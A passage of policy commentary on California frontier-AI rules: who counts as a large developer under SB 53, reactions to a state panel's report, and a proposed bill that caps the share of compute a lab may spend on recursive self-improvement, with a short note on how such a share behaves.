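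The panel would also change who counts as a large frontier developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed that large investments in AI research should be enough to qualify a company, regardless of revenue. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects this and other reactions, including praise from Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project for "fixing scoping in existing state laws."

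This is a good change because it would close the gap for a company that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing, and it is easy for a company to predict. But if legislators changed only the financial test, SB 53 would still not apply to a developer whose models all stayed at or below 10²⁶ FLOP, however much it spent.

Covering all developers is a bigger step, and whether it is reasonable depends on the standard. Everyone could report serious incidents or keep basic records at little cost, but independent testing at every stage would be far too expensive for a student who fine-tunes a small model. The summary describes independent oversight as being for "powerful AI models," so legislators would presumably still need a threshold to determine which models require it.

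The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, which Ziosi co-wrote, is more cautious. Its summary lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It does not endorse a particular test, and puts more weight on gathering evidence and building up independent verification. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the report, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, which such rules would cover.

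According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the next decisions belong to the legislature and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work on the panel's recommendations from January. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the panel's report excellent but noted that it does not settle who should select and pay the independent evaluators.

Becker's bill would take a different approach to counting compute. It would cap the share of a company's computing that goes to recursive self-improvement, instead of setting a number of operations. If a company spends *E* on computing in total and *R* of that on self-improvement, at a cost of *c* per operation, the share is

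(*R*/*c*) / (*E*/*c*) = *R*/*E*.

Because the cap is a share, the cost per operation cancels out, and cheaper hardware can't make the cap obsolete. Better algorithms still can, because the same share will produce more progress every year, which is presumably one reason for reviewing it quarterly. A share also doesn't account for how much computing a lab has in total. A lab that devotes 10% of its 10²⁸ FLOP to self-improvement uses as many operations for it as a lab that devotes all of its 10²⁷ FLOP. Someone also has to decide which computing counts as self-improvement. An AI system that fixes a bug in training software may be doing routine maintenance or helping to build its successor.
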